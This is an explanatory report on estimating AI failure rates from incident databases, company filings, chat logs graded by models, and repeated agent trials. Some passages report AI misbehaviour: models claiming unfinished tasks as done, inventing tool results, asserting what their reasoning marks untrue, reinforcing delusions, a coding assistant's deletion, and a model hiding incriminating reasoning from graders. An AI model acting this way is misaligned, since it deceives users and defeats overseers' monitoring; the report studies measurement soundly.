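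This is weak evidence that a panel would succeed where the model failed, because Abraham and colleagues had also analysed the official record. They also assumed that companies avoid making their cars more dangerous, so that changes in incident counts come mainly from changes in mileage. They therefore largely assumed what a failure rate is supposed to measure. They concede that their reasoning identifies changes in deployment, not in risk.

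### Trends instead of rates

Mengesha and colleagues try to determine whether harm per use rose or fell between two periods, which is a more modest aim than estimating a reliable rate. Their method starts with a question in a fixed form that names the subjects, their opportunity to come to harm, the event to count and the period. One example is "Among US residents who see deepfake investment scams, how many lose money each year?"

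The analyst then estimates harm and exposure for both periods and grades the evidence. Direct measurement, such as official crash reports, ranks highest, followed by estimates from several partial sources, then by a range from experts. If the experts cannot agree, or their range spans more than a factor of 100, the analyst abstains. The whole result takes the grade of its weakest estimate. The trends in harm and exposure together determine which of four categories the result falls into.

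| | Exposure rising | Exposure falling |
|---|---|---|
| Harm per use rising | Escalating | Concentrating |
| Harm per use falling | Mitigating | Receding |

Comparing counts from different periods removes some of the bias from under-reporting. If a database records 10 per cent of harmful events in both years, its counts are far too low but their ratio is correct. If it records 10 per cent one year and 20 per cent the next, the ratio is wrong by a factor of two.

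### The chatbot and self-harm case

The main example concerns conversations in which US users seek support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm. Mengesha and colleagues asked how many of these conversations, in 2024 and in 2025, involved an AI system encouraging such thoughts or failing to discourage them.

The AI Incident Database had two matching incidents for 2024 and 12 for 2025. A language model estimated that these incidents covered two harmful events in 2024 and between 10,014 and 110,025 in 2025. Almost all of the increase came from two entries that summarised broad problems instead of individual cases, so the database could not provide a useful trend.

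Mengesha and colleagues therefore built an estimate from other sources. They took OpenAI's estimate that 0.15 per cent of its weekly users have conversations with signs of suicidal planning and applied it to all US chatbot users, which gave about 4 million such conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. From OpenAI's tests, they estimated that about 60 per cent of responses were undesirable until July 2025, 20 per cent in August and September, and 8 per cent from October. Combining these figures month by month gives 2.4 million harmful conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. The harmful share of these conversations fell from 60 to 33 per cent, which places the case in the "mitigating" category even though the number of harmful conversations rose by 1.6 million.

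To allow for error, they gave each harm estimate an uncertainty factor of 2 and each exposure estimate a factor of 1.5. The harm estimate of 4 million for 2025, for example, has a 95 per cent range from 2 to 8 million. They drew values at random from these ranges many times and classified each draw. The final weights were 58.6 per cent for mitigating, 9.8 per cent for escalating and 31.6 per cent for unclassifiable.

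With these inputs, harm per conversation falls by more than about 5 per cent in 82 per cent of draws and rises by more than that in 14 per cent. To be cautious about the direction of the trend, the method divides only the difference between these two shares, roughly 68 per cent, between the categories and labels the rest unclassifiable. The 58.6 per cent is therefore not the probability that conversations became safer.

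The calculation also treats errors in harm and exposure as independent, although harm is exposure multiplied by the share of undesirable responses. If the number of users is wrong, both estimates are wrong in the same direction, and most of the error cancels out. The conclusion therefore depends mainly on that share, which comes from one company's tests on difficult conversations. Other companies' chatbots may have improved less.

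In the automated-car example, the same method gives mitigating a weight of 91 per cent. This is too high, because the method treats the crash counts as accurate to within about 10 per cent and does not account for the change in reporting rules.

Mengesha and colleagues abstained in three other cases: cyberattacks on large financial firms, wrongful arrests after facial recognition errors, and deepfake investment scams. In the first case, recorded breaches at large firms fell from 117 to 50, but breaches across the financial sector rose from 927 to 1,300. The total number of attacks is unknown because attackers do not report the ones that fail.

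### Units of exposure for hospitals and agents

Better records of use would help only if analysts agreed on what to count. *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance* (Santoro, 2026) describes three possible units for hospitals: every output of a model, every decision a clinician makes with AI advice, and every patient encounter in which an AI system is active. Suppose a hospital records 12 harmful events in 10,000 encounters, which involve 30,000 AI-assisted decisions and 2 million model outputs. The rate is 1.2 per 1,000 encounters, 0.4 per 1,000 decisions or 6 per million outputs. Most electronic health records do not mark which decisions involved AI, so few hospitals could calculate the rate per decision.

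Records of agent failures are likely to be scattered across different kinds of database. The deletion by Replit's coding assistant, for example, could have counted as an AI incident, a software fault or a data loss. Slides from NIST list about seven organisations that track AI or algorithmic incidents, alongside about 23 in incident reporting generally, six that track data breaches and five concerned with software vulnerabilities. The non-profit MITRE runs a site where companies can confidentially report attacks such as model tampering, according to Anti-Corruption Report's *From CEO Deepfakes to AI Slop, AI Incident Tracking Ramps Up*. Confidentiality may encourage companies to report more, but outsiders can't count the reports. Calculating a failure rate from a registry of agent incidents would also require the number of tasks or tool calls.

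### Surveys of firms

Surveys that ask firms whether they have had an AI failure measure the share of firms that had one, not the failure rate per use. Suppose three in four firms say they had at least one failure last year. If failures follow a Poisson process and all firms are alike, firms had an average of 1.4 failures each. That is consistent with a failure rate of 1.4 per 1,000 uses if each firm used AI 1,000 times, or 1.4 per million uses if each used it a million times.

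The share of firms with at least one failure can also rise when reliability stays the same. If every firm doubled its use of AI, the average would rise to 2.8 failures and the share would rise from 75 to 94 per cent. Comparing such surveys year on year therefore has the same weakness as comparing database counts.

The definition of failure matters at least as much. It might cover a leak of customer data, a wrong answer that an employee corrected, or a pilot project that saved no money. Firms that check their systems carefully will find more failures than firms that don't. A sponsor that sells monitoring software benefits from a broad definition and an alarming headline. Its figure may still be correct, but it is hard to interpret without the questionnaire and a description of who answered it.

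Surveys of victims can be more useful because they help to estimate r. Mengesha and colleagues cite research that used surveys from 2005 to 2017 and found that 4.8 per cent of victims of mass-market fraud complained to a government body or a Better Business Bureau, a US consumer organisation. If victims of AI scams behave the same way, there are about 21 victims for every complaint.

### Incidents in company filings

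Companies know about failures that outsiders never see, and companies listed on US stock exchanges must disclose important risks to investors. Chincholikar and Chawla tested whether these disclosures mention known AI incidents. They matched 307 incidents from the AI Incident Database, dated 2019 to 2026, to 21 listed companies. For each incident, they searched the company's filings from the following 12 months.

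Company filings specifically mentioned only four incidents, or 1.3 per cent (95 per cent interval 0.4 to 3.3). They described a legal consequence of another three without identifying the incident. For 278 incidents, the company had included general language about AI risks, but that language matched both the technology and the type of harm in only 84 cases. The incidents that appeared mostly involved large financial losses or formal legal action. Zillow reported a cost of about $304 million, and General Motors reported about $478 million in connection with Cruise.

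These percentages apply only to incidents that reached the press and that Chincholikar and Chawla could link to a listed company. Alphabet and Meta account for more than half of these incidents. A missing disclosure also does not mean that a company broke the law. Companies have to disclose only what a reasonable investor would consider important, which rarely includes a chatbot's harmful answer to one user.

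*Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (2025) found that the share of companies mentioning AI risk in their filings rose from 4 per cent in 2020 to over 43 per cent in 2024. This increase is weak evidence of how often their systems fail, because a company can add a general warning without having had a failure.

*Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) checked for such warnings across a larger set of 1,901 incidents from the AI Incident Database, the OECD monitor and a third database. In half the cases, the company had not disclosed that type of risk either before the incident or in its next regular filing. Filings covered the relevant type of risk for 67 per cent of system failures, such as errors and security breaches, but for only 2 per cent of harms to society, such as damage to the flow of reliable information. Companies reported fewer than 2 per cent of the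 incidents, so their filings can fill few of the gaps in press-based counts.

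## Failure rates from the traffic of chat assistants

Companies that run chat assistants know how much their systems are used, which incident databases don't record. They can therefore estimate a failure rate by drawing a random sample of recorded conversations and dividing the number of failures by the size of the sample. The main published rates come from OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude. Both companies use language models to count the failures. When only one reply in a thousand contains a failure, those models can easily make as many mistakes as there are failures to find.

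### From a log to a rate

The developer chooses a product and a period and samples conversations at random. It defines the failure precisely enough that two readers would usually agree on whether it occurred. A *grader*, usually another language model, labels each sampled conversation or reply. People label a smaller set to find out how often the grader is right. The developer can then report the failure rate per message, conversation or user.

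Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, followed these steps at Anthropic. They looked for conversations that could undermine a user's judgement, either by distorting the user's beliefs about reality or because the user handed moral judgements or personal decisions to the assistant. They sampled 1.5 million conversations with the consumer version of Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. A small, cheap model discarded irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical work, and kept 110,233. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated the potential for undermining judgement in each of these as none, mild, moderate or severe.

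To check the larger model, one person rated 50 conversations on seven scales. The model gave the same rating as the person 74 per cent of the time and came within one step 96 per cent of the time. In a separate check on 5,000 conversations, the small model discarded 12 per cent of those that the larger model rated moderate or severe on at least one scale. Both checks used conversations on which users had sent feedback, and the 50 were chosen to include many severe cases, so neither check measures how often the models err in ordinary traffic.

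### Messages, conversations and users

As with hospital records, the failure rate depends on the unit counted. Suppose an assistant has a million users in one week, and a perfect grader finds 5,000 bad replies. Many of these replies come from the same conversations, and some users have several bad conversations.

| Unit | Total in the week | With at least one failure | Rate per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
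| Replies | 50 million | 5,000 | 10 |
| Conversations | 5 million | 2,000 | 40 |
| Users | 1 million | 1,500 | 150 |

A rate per user also depends on the period it covers. The weekly rate here is 0.15 per cent. Suppose 1.5 million people use the assistant over four weeks. The four-week rate is 0.1 per cent if the same 1,500 people encounter failures every week, and 0.4 per cent if 1,500 different people do each week.

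A rate per reply is most useful for comparing two versions of a model, because it depends least on how much people chat. A rate per user shows how many people a failure reaches. For some failures, only a rate per conversation makes sense. Sharma and colleagues found that most of the conversations likely to distort a user's beliefs grew worse as they went on, and a grader given one reply at a time could miss this.

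### Users in distress

In October 2025 OpenAI published *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations*. *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses* estimates how many ChatGPT users show signs of a mental health crisis, and claims that the assistant had become better at handling such conversations. The figures below are from that publication, and the last column compares OpenAI's 3 October update with the mid-August version of GPT-5.

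| Sign of distress | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | Claimed fall in undesired responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 65% |
| Suicidal planning or thoughts | 0.15% | 0.05% | 65% |
| Emotional reliance on ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | About 80% |

In the suicide row, the share of users covers only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the share of messages also includes implicit signs of suicidal thoughts, so the two can't be compared. ChatGPT had roughly 800 million weekly users at the time, from which The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* calculated that 560,000 people a week might show signs of psychosis or mania and 1.2 million might show signs of suicidal intent. The groups overlap, so adding them would count some people twice.

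None of these percentages is a failure rate. A person who tells ChatGPT about suicidal thoughts has not met a failure unless the reply is bad. For one kind of distress,

failures per message = d × f,

where d is the share of messages that show distress and f is the share of those messages that get an undesired response. OpenAI published d. For f it published only the relative change. A 65 per cent fall could mean that undesired responses to messages about suicide fell from 40 to 14 per cent, or from 1 to 0.35 per cent. With d at 0.05 per cent, that is the difference between 7 failures per 100,000 messages and 0.2.

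OpenAI did give absolute figures for its tests, each with more than 1,000 difficult conversations. Undesired responses fell from 23 to 9 per cent on suicide and self-harm, from 73 to 8 per cent on other mental health emergencies, and from 50 to 3 per cent on emotional reliance. But OpenAI chose conversations that were likely to produce failures, and it warns that the error rates do not represent average traffic. Mengesha and colleagues based their estimate of 4 million harmful conversations in 2025 on such tests, so it is probably too high.

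Even experts disagree about what counts as an undesired response. Pairs of clinicians who rated ChatGPT's replies for OpenAI agreed 71 to 77 per cent of the time. If both clinicians in a pair were equally accurate and erred independently, 74 per cent agreement would mean each was wrong about 15 per cent of the time.

### Conversations that undermine judgement

Sharma and colleagues also rated the user's vulnerability separately from the conversation's potential to distort beliefs. About one conversation in 300 involved a severely vulnerable user, such as someone in acute crisis. Severe potential to distort beliefs was rarer, at 0.076 per cent, or about one conversation in 1,300. If there were 100 million conversations a day, a figure they assume for illustration, 76,000 of them would have this severe potential.

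Only some of their categories measure something close to a failure rate for the model. A conversation is rated severe for distorted beliefs if Claude confirms a delusion or supplies fabricated information, which is a fault in the answer. It is rated severe for moral judgements or actions if the user systematically leaves these to Claude, so the rating depends heavily on the user. Two users could get the same advice, and only the conversation with the one who kept coming back for more would be rated severe.

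The rate also varied widely by subject. About 8 per cent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for some kind of distortion, compared with under 1 per cent of those on software development, which made up about 40 per cent of traffic.

### Failures per 100,000 replies

OpenAI researchers have since published absolute rates. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) measured 20 kinds of failure in ChatGPT traffic to test forecasts they had made from older conversations. The rates below are for GPT-5.4 Thinking, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, and come from about 700,000 conversations between 12 and 26 March 2026. A grader based on GPT-5 labelled only the last reply in each conversation.

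| Failure | Per 100,000 replies | About one reply in |
|---|---|---|
| Presents as true something its reasoning marks as untrue | 322 | 310 |
| Claims to have finished a task that it has not | 259 | 390 |
| Misstates or invents the results of a tool | 207 | 480 |
| Disallowed sexual content | 110 | 910 |
| Encourages harmful emotional dependence | 32 | 3,100 |
| Reinforces delusional, manic or paranoid beliefs | 5.2 | 19,000 |
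| Unsafe help with self-harm or suicide | 3.7 | 27,000 |

The last row represents only about 26 replies. Chance alone gives it a 95 per cent interval from 2.4 to 5.4 per 100,000.

Dividing these rates by OpenAI's earlier estimates of distress gives only an unreliable estimate of f. For the first GPT-5 model, Williams and colleagues found 5.6 self-harm failures per 100,000 replies between August and November 2025. OpenAI had estimated that 50 messages per 100,000 showed signs of suicidal thoughts, which suggests that about 11 per cent of such messages got an unsafe answer. The same calculation for delusions, using the GPT-5.4 rate, suggests that about half of the messages showing signs of delusions got an unsafe answer. That is hard to believe, because an earlier model had passed 92 per cent of OpenAI's difficult tests on the subject. The two publications probably define delusions differently,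 and they may define suicidal messages differently too.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, the company's newest flagship model, gives no failure rate for chat traffic. It reports tests and a simulation of 54,000 internal coding tasks, in which Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor.

### Correcting for the grader's mistakes

A grader can miss failures and can also flag acceptable replies. Its sensitivity, s, is the share of failures it flags. Its specificity, c, is the share of acceptable replies it does not flag. Suppose the true failure rate, t, is 0.1 per cent, s is 90 per cent and c is 99.9 per cent. A million replies then contain 1,000 failures, and the grader flags 900 of them. It also flags 0.1 per cent of the 999,000 acceptable replies, or 999. In total it flags 1,899 replies, so the measured failure rate is 0.19 per cent,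 nearly twice the true rate.

In general, the rate g that the grader reports is

g = s × t + (1 − c) × (1 − t).

Collecting the terms in t gives g = (s + c − 1) × t + (1 − c), and therefore

t = (g + c − 1) / (s + c − 1).

With the figures above, t = (0.001899 − 0.001) / 0.899 = 0.001, the true rate. Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends it for language-model graders, with s and c estimated from replies that people have labelled.

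The correction works only if the developer knows c very precisely. Suppose g is still 0.19 per cent but c is uncertain.

| Assumed specificity | Corrected failure rate |
|---|---|
| 99.95% | 0.156% |
| 99.90% | 0.100% |
| 99.85% | 0.044% |
| 99.80% | −0.011% |

Changing c by 0.05 percentage points changes the corrected rate by more than half. In the last row, the assumed false alarm rate is higher than the flag rate, so the formula gives a negative number, a limitation that *A Priori Determination of the Pretest Probability* (2024) points out. Sensitivity matters much less. If s were 80 per cent instead of 90, the corrected rate would be 0.113 per cent.

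*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when s + c − 1 is small, as it is for a grader that does little better than guess. Here it is 0.899, which is excellent. The trouble arises because the failure is so rare that false alarms are as common as real failures.

Estimating c precisely takes many labels. If people check 3,000 acceptable replies and the grader has flagged three, the estimate of c is 99.9 per cent, but the Poisson interval for the false alarm rate is 0.02 to 0.29 per cent. The corrected failure rate could be from zero to 0.19 per cent. With 100 false alarms in 100,000 acceptable replies, the interval for the false alarm rate narrows to 0.08 to 0.12 per cent.

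Having people review a sample of the replies that the grader flagged takes much less work. In the example, 47 per cent of the flags are correct. A review of 400 flags would measure that share to within about 5 percentage points, and the failure rate to within about 10 per cent of its value, provided s is known. Finding the failures that the grader misses still takes a lot of work, because the 100 missed failures lie among 998,000 unflagged replies and a reviewer would have to read about 10,000 of them to find one.

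*Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a grader, for an agent that carries out transactions with customers, that misses far more than this one. It detected only about a fifth of the kinds of defect present. On one set of conversations it reported no defects, so no formula could recover a failure rate from its results there.

OpenAI concedes that for very rare conditions even an accurate test can flag more healthy people than sick ones. It estimates that 0.01 per cent of messages show signs of psychosis or mania. If that were the true rate, the grader in the example would flag 0.11 per cent. If OpenAI's figure is not corrected for grader error, its own grader must have at most a tenth of that grader's false-alarm rate, because false alarms alone can't exceed the reported rate. They could still account for most of it. Williams and colleagues say their rates come from validated but possibly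 imperfect graders, and don't report the graders' sensitivity or specificity. Four false alarms per 100,000 replies would be enough to explain every self-harm failure in their table.

The Anthropic study has the same weakness. Its rate of 0.076 per cent corresponds to about 1,140 conversations, or 1 per cent of the 110,233 that reached the larger model. If that model wrongly rated 1 in 100 of them as severe, those errors could account for every case. That is unlikely, since the summaries describe many convincing cases, but the check against human ratings is too small to show how many are real. By the rule of three, even 50 correct ratings out of 50 would be consistent with an error rate as high as 6 per cent. Sharma and colleagues say that their method does not give high-precision estimates.

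False alarms also distort comparisons. If the true rate in the example fell by 65 per cent, to 0.035 per cent, the rate measured with the grader would fall by only 31 per cent, from 0.19 to 0.13 per cent. So a developer that relies on uncorrected labels may understate its progress. But this assumes that the grader stays equally accurate. If a new version's style triggers fewer false alarms, the reported rate can fall even if the true rate does not.

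### What the logs leave out

Williams and colleagues used only conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They left out temporary chats, business accounts, conversations with attached files, OpenAI's coding product and everything that other companies build on its models, so their rates would not cover an airline's chatbot that ran on GPT-5.4. People may also choose a temporary chat because the subject is sensitive. If the missing conversations made up a tenth of the total and had three times the failure rate of the rest, the true overall rate would be 20 per cent higher than the measured one.

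Many failures cannot be detected from the text alone. The most common failure in OpenAI's table includes only statements that are identified as untrue in the model's reasoning. An ordinary factual error is not counted if it goes unquestioned in the reasoning and by the user, so 322 per 100,000 is not the rate at which ChatGPT makes false statements. Graders that read the reasoning may also start to miss more failures. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra is less likely than its predecessor to include incriminating information in its reasoning, which could lower a measured failure rate without any change in behaviour.

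Sharma and colleagues found that users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion, and to conversations in which they seemed to have accepted a false belief and acted on it. A developer that looked for failures among low-rated conversations would miss most of these conversations.

Some harm happens after the conversation ends. Sharma and colleagues found signs that users had acted on distorted beliefs in 0.048 per cent of conversations, and that they regretted something they had done, such as sending a message Claude had drafted, in 0.018 per cent. They think these figures are probably a lower bound, because someone who regrets a message may never return to say so. They studied each conversation separately, so they could not see a user's dependence build up over months.

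### Who can check the figures

Each company writes its own definitions, chooses the sample and decides what to publish. Each also grades its assistant with its own models, which may miss the same errors the assistant misses.

Developers work this way to protect users' privacy and because there are too many conversations to read. At two minutes each, reading 1.5 million conversations would take 50,000 hours. Anthropic let no person read the conversations in its main sample, and researchers saw only summaries of groups of similar ones. This privacy protection also rules out the easiest way to correct for false alarms, which is to have people read a few hundred flagged conversations. Developers could ask the users in those conversations for permission, though those who agree may differ from those who refuse.

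Williams and colleagues propose that outsiders use WildChat, a public collection of conversations from people who got free access to older ChatGPT models in 2023 and 2024 and agreed to publication. An auditor can have a new model answer the last message in each conversation, then grade the replies. When Williams and colleagues tried this, the rates differed from those in real traffic by an average factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 when they started from OpenAI's own recent logs. That is accurate enough to tell common failures from rare ones, but not to verify a claim such as a 65 per cent fall. WildChat's users also probably confided less because they knew that strangers would read their conversations.

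Sharma and colleagues have published their grading instructions so that other companies can measure the same thing. Using the same instructions would make rates from different assistants more comparable, but each company would still have to run the graders itself.

An outside auditor could learn more by working inside the company's systems. The auditor would draw the random sample there, run an independent grader as well as the company's, and take away only the counts and, where users had agreed to release them, the cases on which the graders disagreed. The company would still control which products and users the logs covered, so the auditor would also need to know how much traffic the logs left out.

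## Repeated trials and the spread of failures over tasks, runs and copies

A traffic log usually contains each conversation only once, so an auditor can't tell from it whether a failed request would fail again. Researchers can find out by running the same task many times under controlled conditions. They can then measure how failures are spread over tasks and over runs of one task, which an average failure rate doesn't show.

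### Two agents with the same average

Suppose two agents both succeed in 90 per cent of attempts. The *uniform* agent has a 90 per cent chance of success on every task. The *all-or-nothing* agent always succeeds on 90 per cent of tasks and always fails on the rest. If a user picks a task at random and runs it eight times, the probability of succeeding all eight times is 0.9^8, or 43 per cent, for the uniform agent and 90 per cent for the all-or-nothing agent.

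The uniform agent suits a user who can retry, while a company that runs the same jobs every night and can find the ones that fail and give them to a person would prefer the all-or-nothing agent.

*All-of-k success*, written pass^k, is the probability that k independent attempts at the same task all succeed. Pass@k is the probability that at least one attempt succeeds. If p is the agent's chance of success on a task, all-of-k success is the average of p^k over tasks. This average exceeds the k-th power of the average success rate unless p is the same for every task. Tran-Truong and Le (2026), in *Measuring the Unmeasurable*, treat a large gap between the two as a warning that runs share something, such as a task's difficulty or a cached result.

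To estimate all-of-k success for one task, researchers take every possible set of k runs and calculate the share that contain no failure. If an agent succeeds in 18 of 20 runs, 35 per cent of the sets of eight contain no failure. Raising the observed success rate, 18/20, to the eighth power gives 43 per cent. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, explain that this second method gives estimates that are too high on average, because chance variation in the observed rate raises the average of its k-th power.

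### Between the two extremes

Most agents fall somewhere between uniform and all-or-nothing. The *beta-binomial model* describes these cases with two numbers, a and b. Each task's p comes from a beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1 with an average of a/(a + b), and runs of the task then succeed independently with probability p. Two runs of the same task have a correlation of

ρ = 1 / (a + b + 1),

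and all-of-k success is

a/(a + b) × (a + 1)/(a + b + 1) × … × (a + k − 1)/(a + b + k − 1).

All four agents below succeed in 90 per cent of attempts.

| Agent | ρ | Eight successes in eight runs | At least one success in eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0 | 43% | over 99.9% |
| a = 9, b = 1 | 0.09 | 53% | over 99.9% |
| a = 0.9, b = 0.1 | 0.5 | 76% | 98% |
| All-or-nothing | 1 | 90% | 90% |

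Real results tend towards the lower half of the table. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) fitted a and b to the results of 16 language models that each attempted 99 programming problems five times. Both were far below 1 for every model, so on most problems a model was almost certain to succeed or almost certain to fail. If both were 0.2, for example, ρ would be 0.71.

Agents on longer tasks behave similarly. METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, publishes the results of its repeated runs. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) reports that Nguyen and Fithian found all of a model's runs on a task had the same outcome in 83 per cent of cases, compared with about 60 per cent expected if runs were independent.

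### Whether more capable agents are more reliable

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on two benchmarks. The first, GAIA, has 165 tasks that involve web browsing and files. The second was the airline set of τ-bench, which simulates customer service. The study used only 26 of its 50 tasks because the other 24 contain errors such as wrong answer keys. The researchers ran each model five times on every task, with its adjustable randomness turned off where possible. They also ran the tasks with reworded instructions, with deliberate tool faults and with changed data formats.

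Twelve measures cover four properties. *Consistency* is how similar repeated runs are in outcome, actions and cost. *Robustness* is how much of its accuracy the agent keeps under rewordings, faults and format changes. *Predictability* is how well the agent's stated confidence matches its results. *Safety* combines how often the agent breaks rules with how much harm results. The overall score averages the first three and leaves safety out, because an average could hide rare but severe failures.

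Overall reliability rose only slightly over the two years, with moderate gains on τ-bench and hardly any on GAIA. Recent models broke fewer rules and stated their confidence more accurately. Most models handled faults and new formats well, but rewording an instruction still made some fail. Agents chose similar actions from run to run but took them in different orders. Outcomes remained inconsistent, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones.

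The last result partly reflects how the study scores consistency. For each task the score is (2q − 1)², where q is the share of runs that succeed. An agent that fails all five runs therefore scores 1, the same as an agent that succeeds in all five, and one that succeeds in three scores 0.04. If a model went from failing every task to succeeding half the time, its average score would fall from 1 to about 0.2. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models also vary more because they can solve a task in more ways.

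All-of-k success avoids this problem because it cannot fall when p rises. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) reports it for agents that ran 507 simulated business tasks 20 times each. GPT-5.2, an older OpenAI model, succeeded in 46 per cent of attempts and had an all-of-20 success of 12 per cent. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 58 per cent of attempts and had an all-of-20 success of 47 per cent. Its average success was about a quarter higher than GPT-5.2's, while its all-of-20 success was nearly four times as high.

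The 12 per cent is somewhat too high because it comes from the shortcut. GPT-5.2 succeeded in all 20 runs on 44 tasks, or 9 per cent. Astra's figure probably has a similar bias, but an error of a few percentage points would not change the comparison.

Rankings also depend on the measure. Astra came fifth on average success but second on the share of tasks solved in all 20 runs, behind Claude Opus 5 at 48 per cent. Kimi-K3 solved 94 per cent of tasks at least once, the highest share, but solved only 18 per cent in all 20 runs.

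A higher average can also hide losses on individual tasks. Milletarì and Kundu tested Qwen3.8-27B on the same benchmark before and after further training. Its average success rate rose in all five business areas. It succeeded more often on 291 tasks but less often on 126, although chance explains some of these changes. The share of tasks it solved at least once in 20 runs barely changed, so the training mainly made it more dependable on tasks it could already do.

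### One prompt a hundred times

Safety tests often run each prompt only once or a few times. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) compared three runs per prompt with 100, using about 90 prompts from a safety benchmark. It tested GPT-4o and three small open-weight models, all well behind today's best. All four failed on some runs even with randomness set to zero, and the estimated failure rates depended heavily on the definition of failure.

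| What counts as a failure | Gemma 3N | GPT-OSS-20B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful reply | 5.4% | 1.3% | 4.2 |
| Harmful reply, or failure to refuse | 19.5% | 1.7% | 11.4 |
| Either of these, or gibberish | 19.5% | 7.8% | 2.5 |

For every model, fewer prompts remained free of failures after 100 runs than after three. This would happen with any model that sometimes fails. A prompt with a 2 per cent failure rate has a 94 per cent chance of producing no failures in three runs and a 13 per cent chance of producing none in 100. Broadwater takes the drop as evidence that short tests miss failures, but three runs per prompt still give a fair estimate of the average failure rate. The extra runs are useful mainly for identifying which prompts cause the failures.

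Rerunning old prompts also adds less information about the average than running new ones. In an example from Milletarì and Kundu, an agent runs 20 tasks 20 times each. Treating the 400 runs as independent gives a standard error of 2.5 percentage points for the agent's success rate on similar tasks. The correct figure is 7.3 points, because the runs cover only 20 different tasks.

Statisticians measure this loss with the *design effect*. Suppose trials come in groups of m, and two trials in the same group have a correlation of ρ. Each trial then adds its own variance plus a share ρ for each of the other m − 1 trials in its group. The variance of the average is therefore larger than for independent trials by the factor

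1 + (m − 1)ρ.

The *effective sample size* is the number of trials divided by this factor. Broadwater collected 9,000 replies from each model, 100 for each of 90 prompts. If ρ were 0.5, the design effect would be 50.5, and the 9,000 replies would measure the average about as precisely as 178 replies, each to a different prompt.

### A half-life for agents

Longer tasks give an agent more chances to fail. METR measures length by how long a task takes a skilled human, and an agent's *50 per cent time horizon* is the length at which it succeeds half the time. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant hazard, the same risk of failure in every minute of human working time. If h is the horizon, the chance of completing a task of length t is then

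S(t) = 2^(−t/h),

which makes h a half-life. One reason to expect this is that a task consists of many steps, any of which can end the attempt.

The hypothesis predicts how quickly the horizon shrinks as a user demands more reliability. An agent with a two-hour half-life would succeed 80 per cent of the time on 39-minute tasks, about a third of its horizon. It would reach 99 per cent only on tasks shorter than two minutes.

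Later analyses found that success falls more slowly with task length than a constant hazard would predict. Zhao reports that Hamilton fitted the curve S(t) = e^(−(t/s)^κ), where s sets the time scale, κ = 1 means a constant hazard and κ below 1 means a falling hazard. The best models had κ between 0.6 and 0.9. At κ = 0.6, the agent with a two-hour horizon would succeed on 20 per cent of eight-hour tasks instead of 6 per cent, but its 80 per cent horizon would be only 18 minutes. In 2026 Ord concluded that the hazard probably falls as a task goes on.

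### Why unequal units show a falling hazard

A group's hazard, the rate of failure among members that have not yet failed, can fall over time even if no member improves, because the members most likely to fail tend to drop out first. Proschan explained this for machines in 1963. Suppose half of an assistant's conversations have a 2 per cent chance of failure at each turn and the other half have a 30 per cent chance. At the first turn, 16 per cent of all conversations fail. By the eighth turn, the higher-risk conversations make up only 9 per cent of those still running, so just 4.4 per cent of the remaining conversations fail at that turn.

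Tasks of unequal difficulty have the same effect on an agent's success curve. Zhao simulated tasks that each had a constant hazard but differed in difficulty, and the fitted κ was 0.53. Zhao proves that a curve with κ below 1 is consistent with a hazard that falls, stays constant or rises within each task, so a better fit to the same curve could not show which of these is happening.

Repeated runs can help show whether the hazard changes within a task. Suppose a task has a constant hazard z. One run of length t succeeds with probability e^(−zt), and two runs both succeed with probability e^(−2zt), the same as the chance that one run succeeds on a task of equal difficulty but twice the length. The two probabilities remain equal when averaged over tasks of unequal difficulty, so an agent's chance of completing 30-minute tasks twice in a row should equal its chance of completing one-hour tasks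 once. The single task that matches two runs is more than twice as long if the hazard falls within tasks, and less than twice as long if it rises.

If the hazard is constant, the 50 per cent horizon should be four times shorter for four successes in a row than for one. According to Zhao, Merlet Echavarría found that it was only about 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter in METR's data, which suggests a rising hazard.

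Zhao's own test used two releases of METR's data, with 170 and 228 tasks, and found no reliable sign of a falling hazard in any model. For the five most capable models in the older release, the results pointed to a rising hazard. The results from the newer release are less clear. Nine of its ten most capable models showed a rising hazard in the main analysis, but none did when Zhao used only tasks for which METR had measured human completion times.

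The hazard may rise because errors build up as an agent works, or because difficulty grows faster than the time a human needs. Zhao points out that researchers would have to test the same task at several lengths to tell which explanation is right. The preprint's test also assumes that difficulty per minute is spread the same way among short and long tasks, which the data cannot confirm. The preprint has a single author, who used AI assistants for much of the mathematics. It makes a strong case that a falling success curve does not prove a falling hazard, but its evidence for a rising hazard is weaker.

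The mixture effect may also explain a puzzling result in *Time-To-Inconsistency* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2025), which asked nine models 700 exam-style questions and kept the conversations in which the first answer was correct. It then challenged each answer up to eight times, for example by claiming that an expert disagreed, and recorded when the model first abandoned it. The data cover 36,951 turns. An abrupt change between one challenge and the next sharply raised the hazard, but the hazard was lower in conversations that had already changed a lot.

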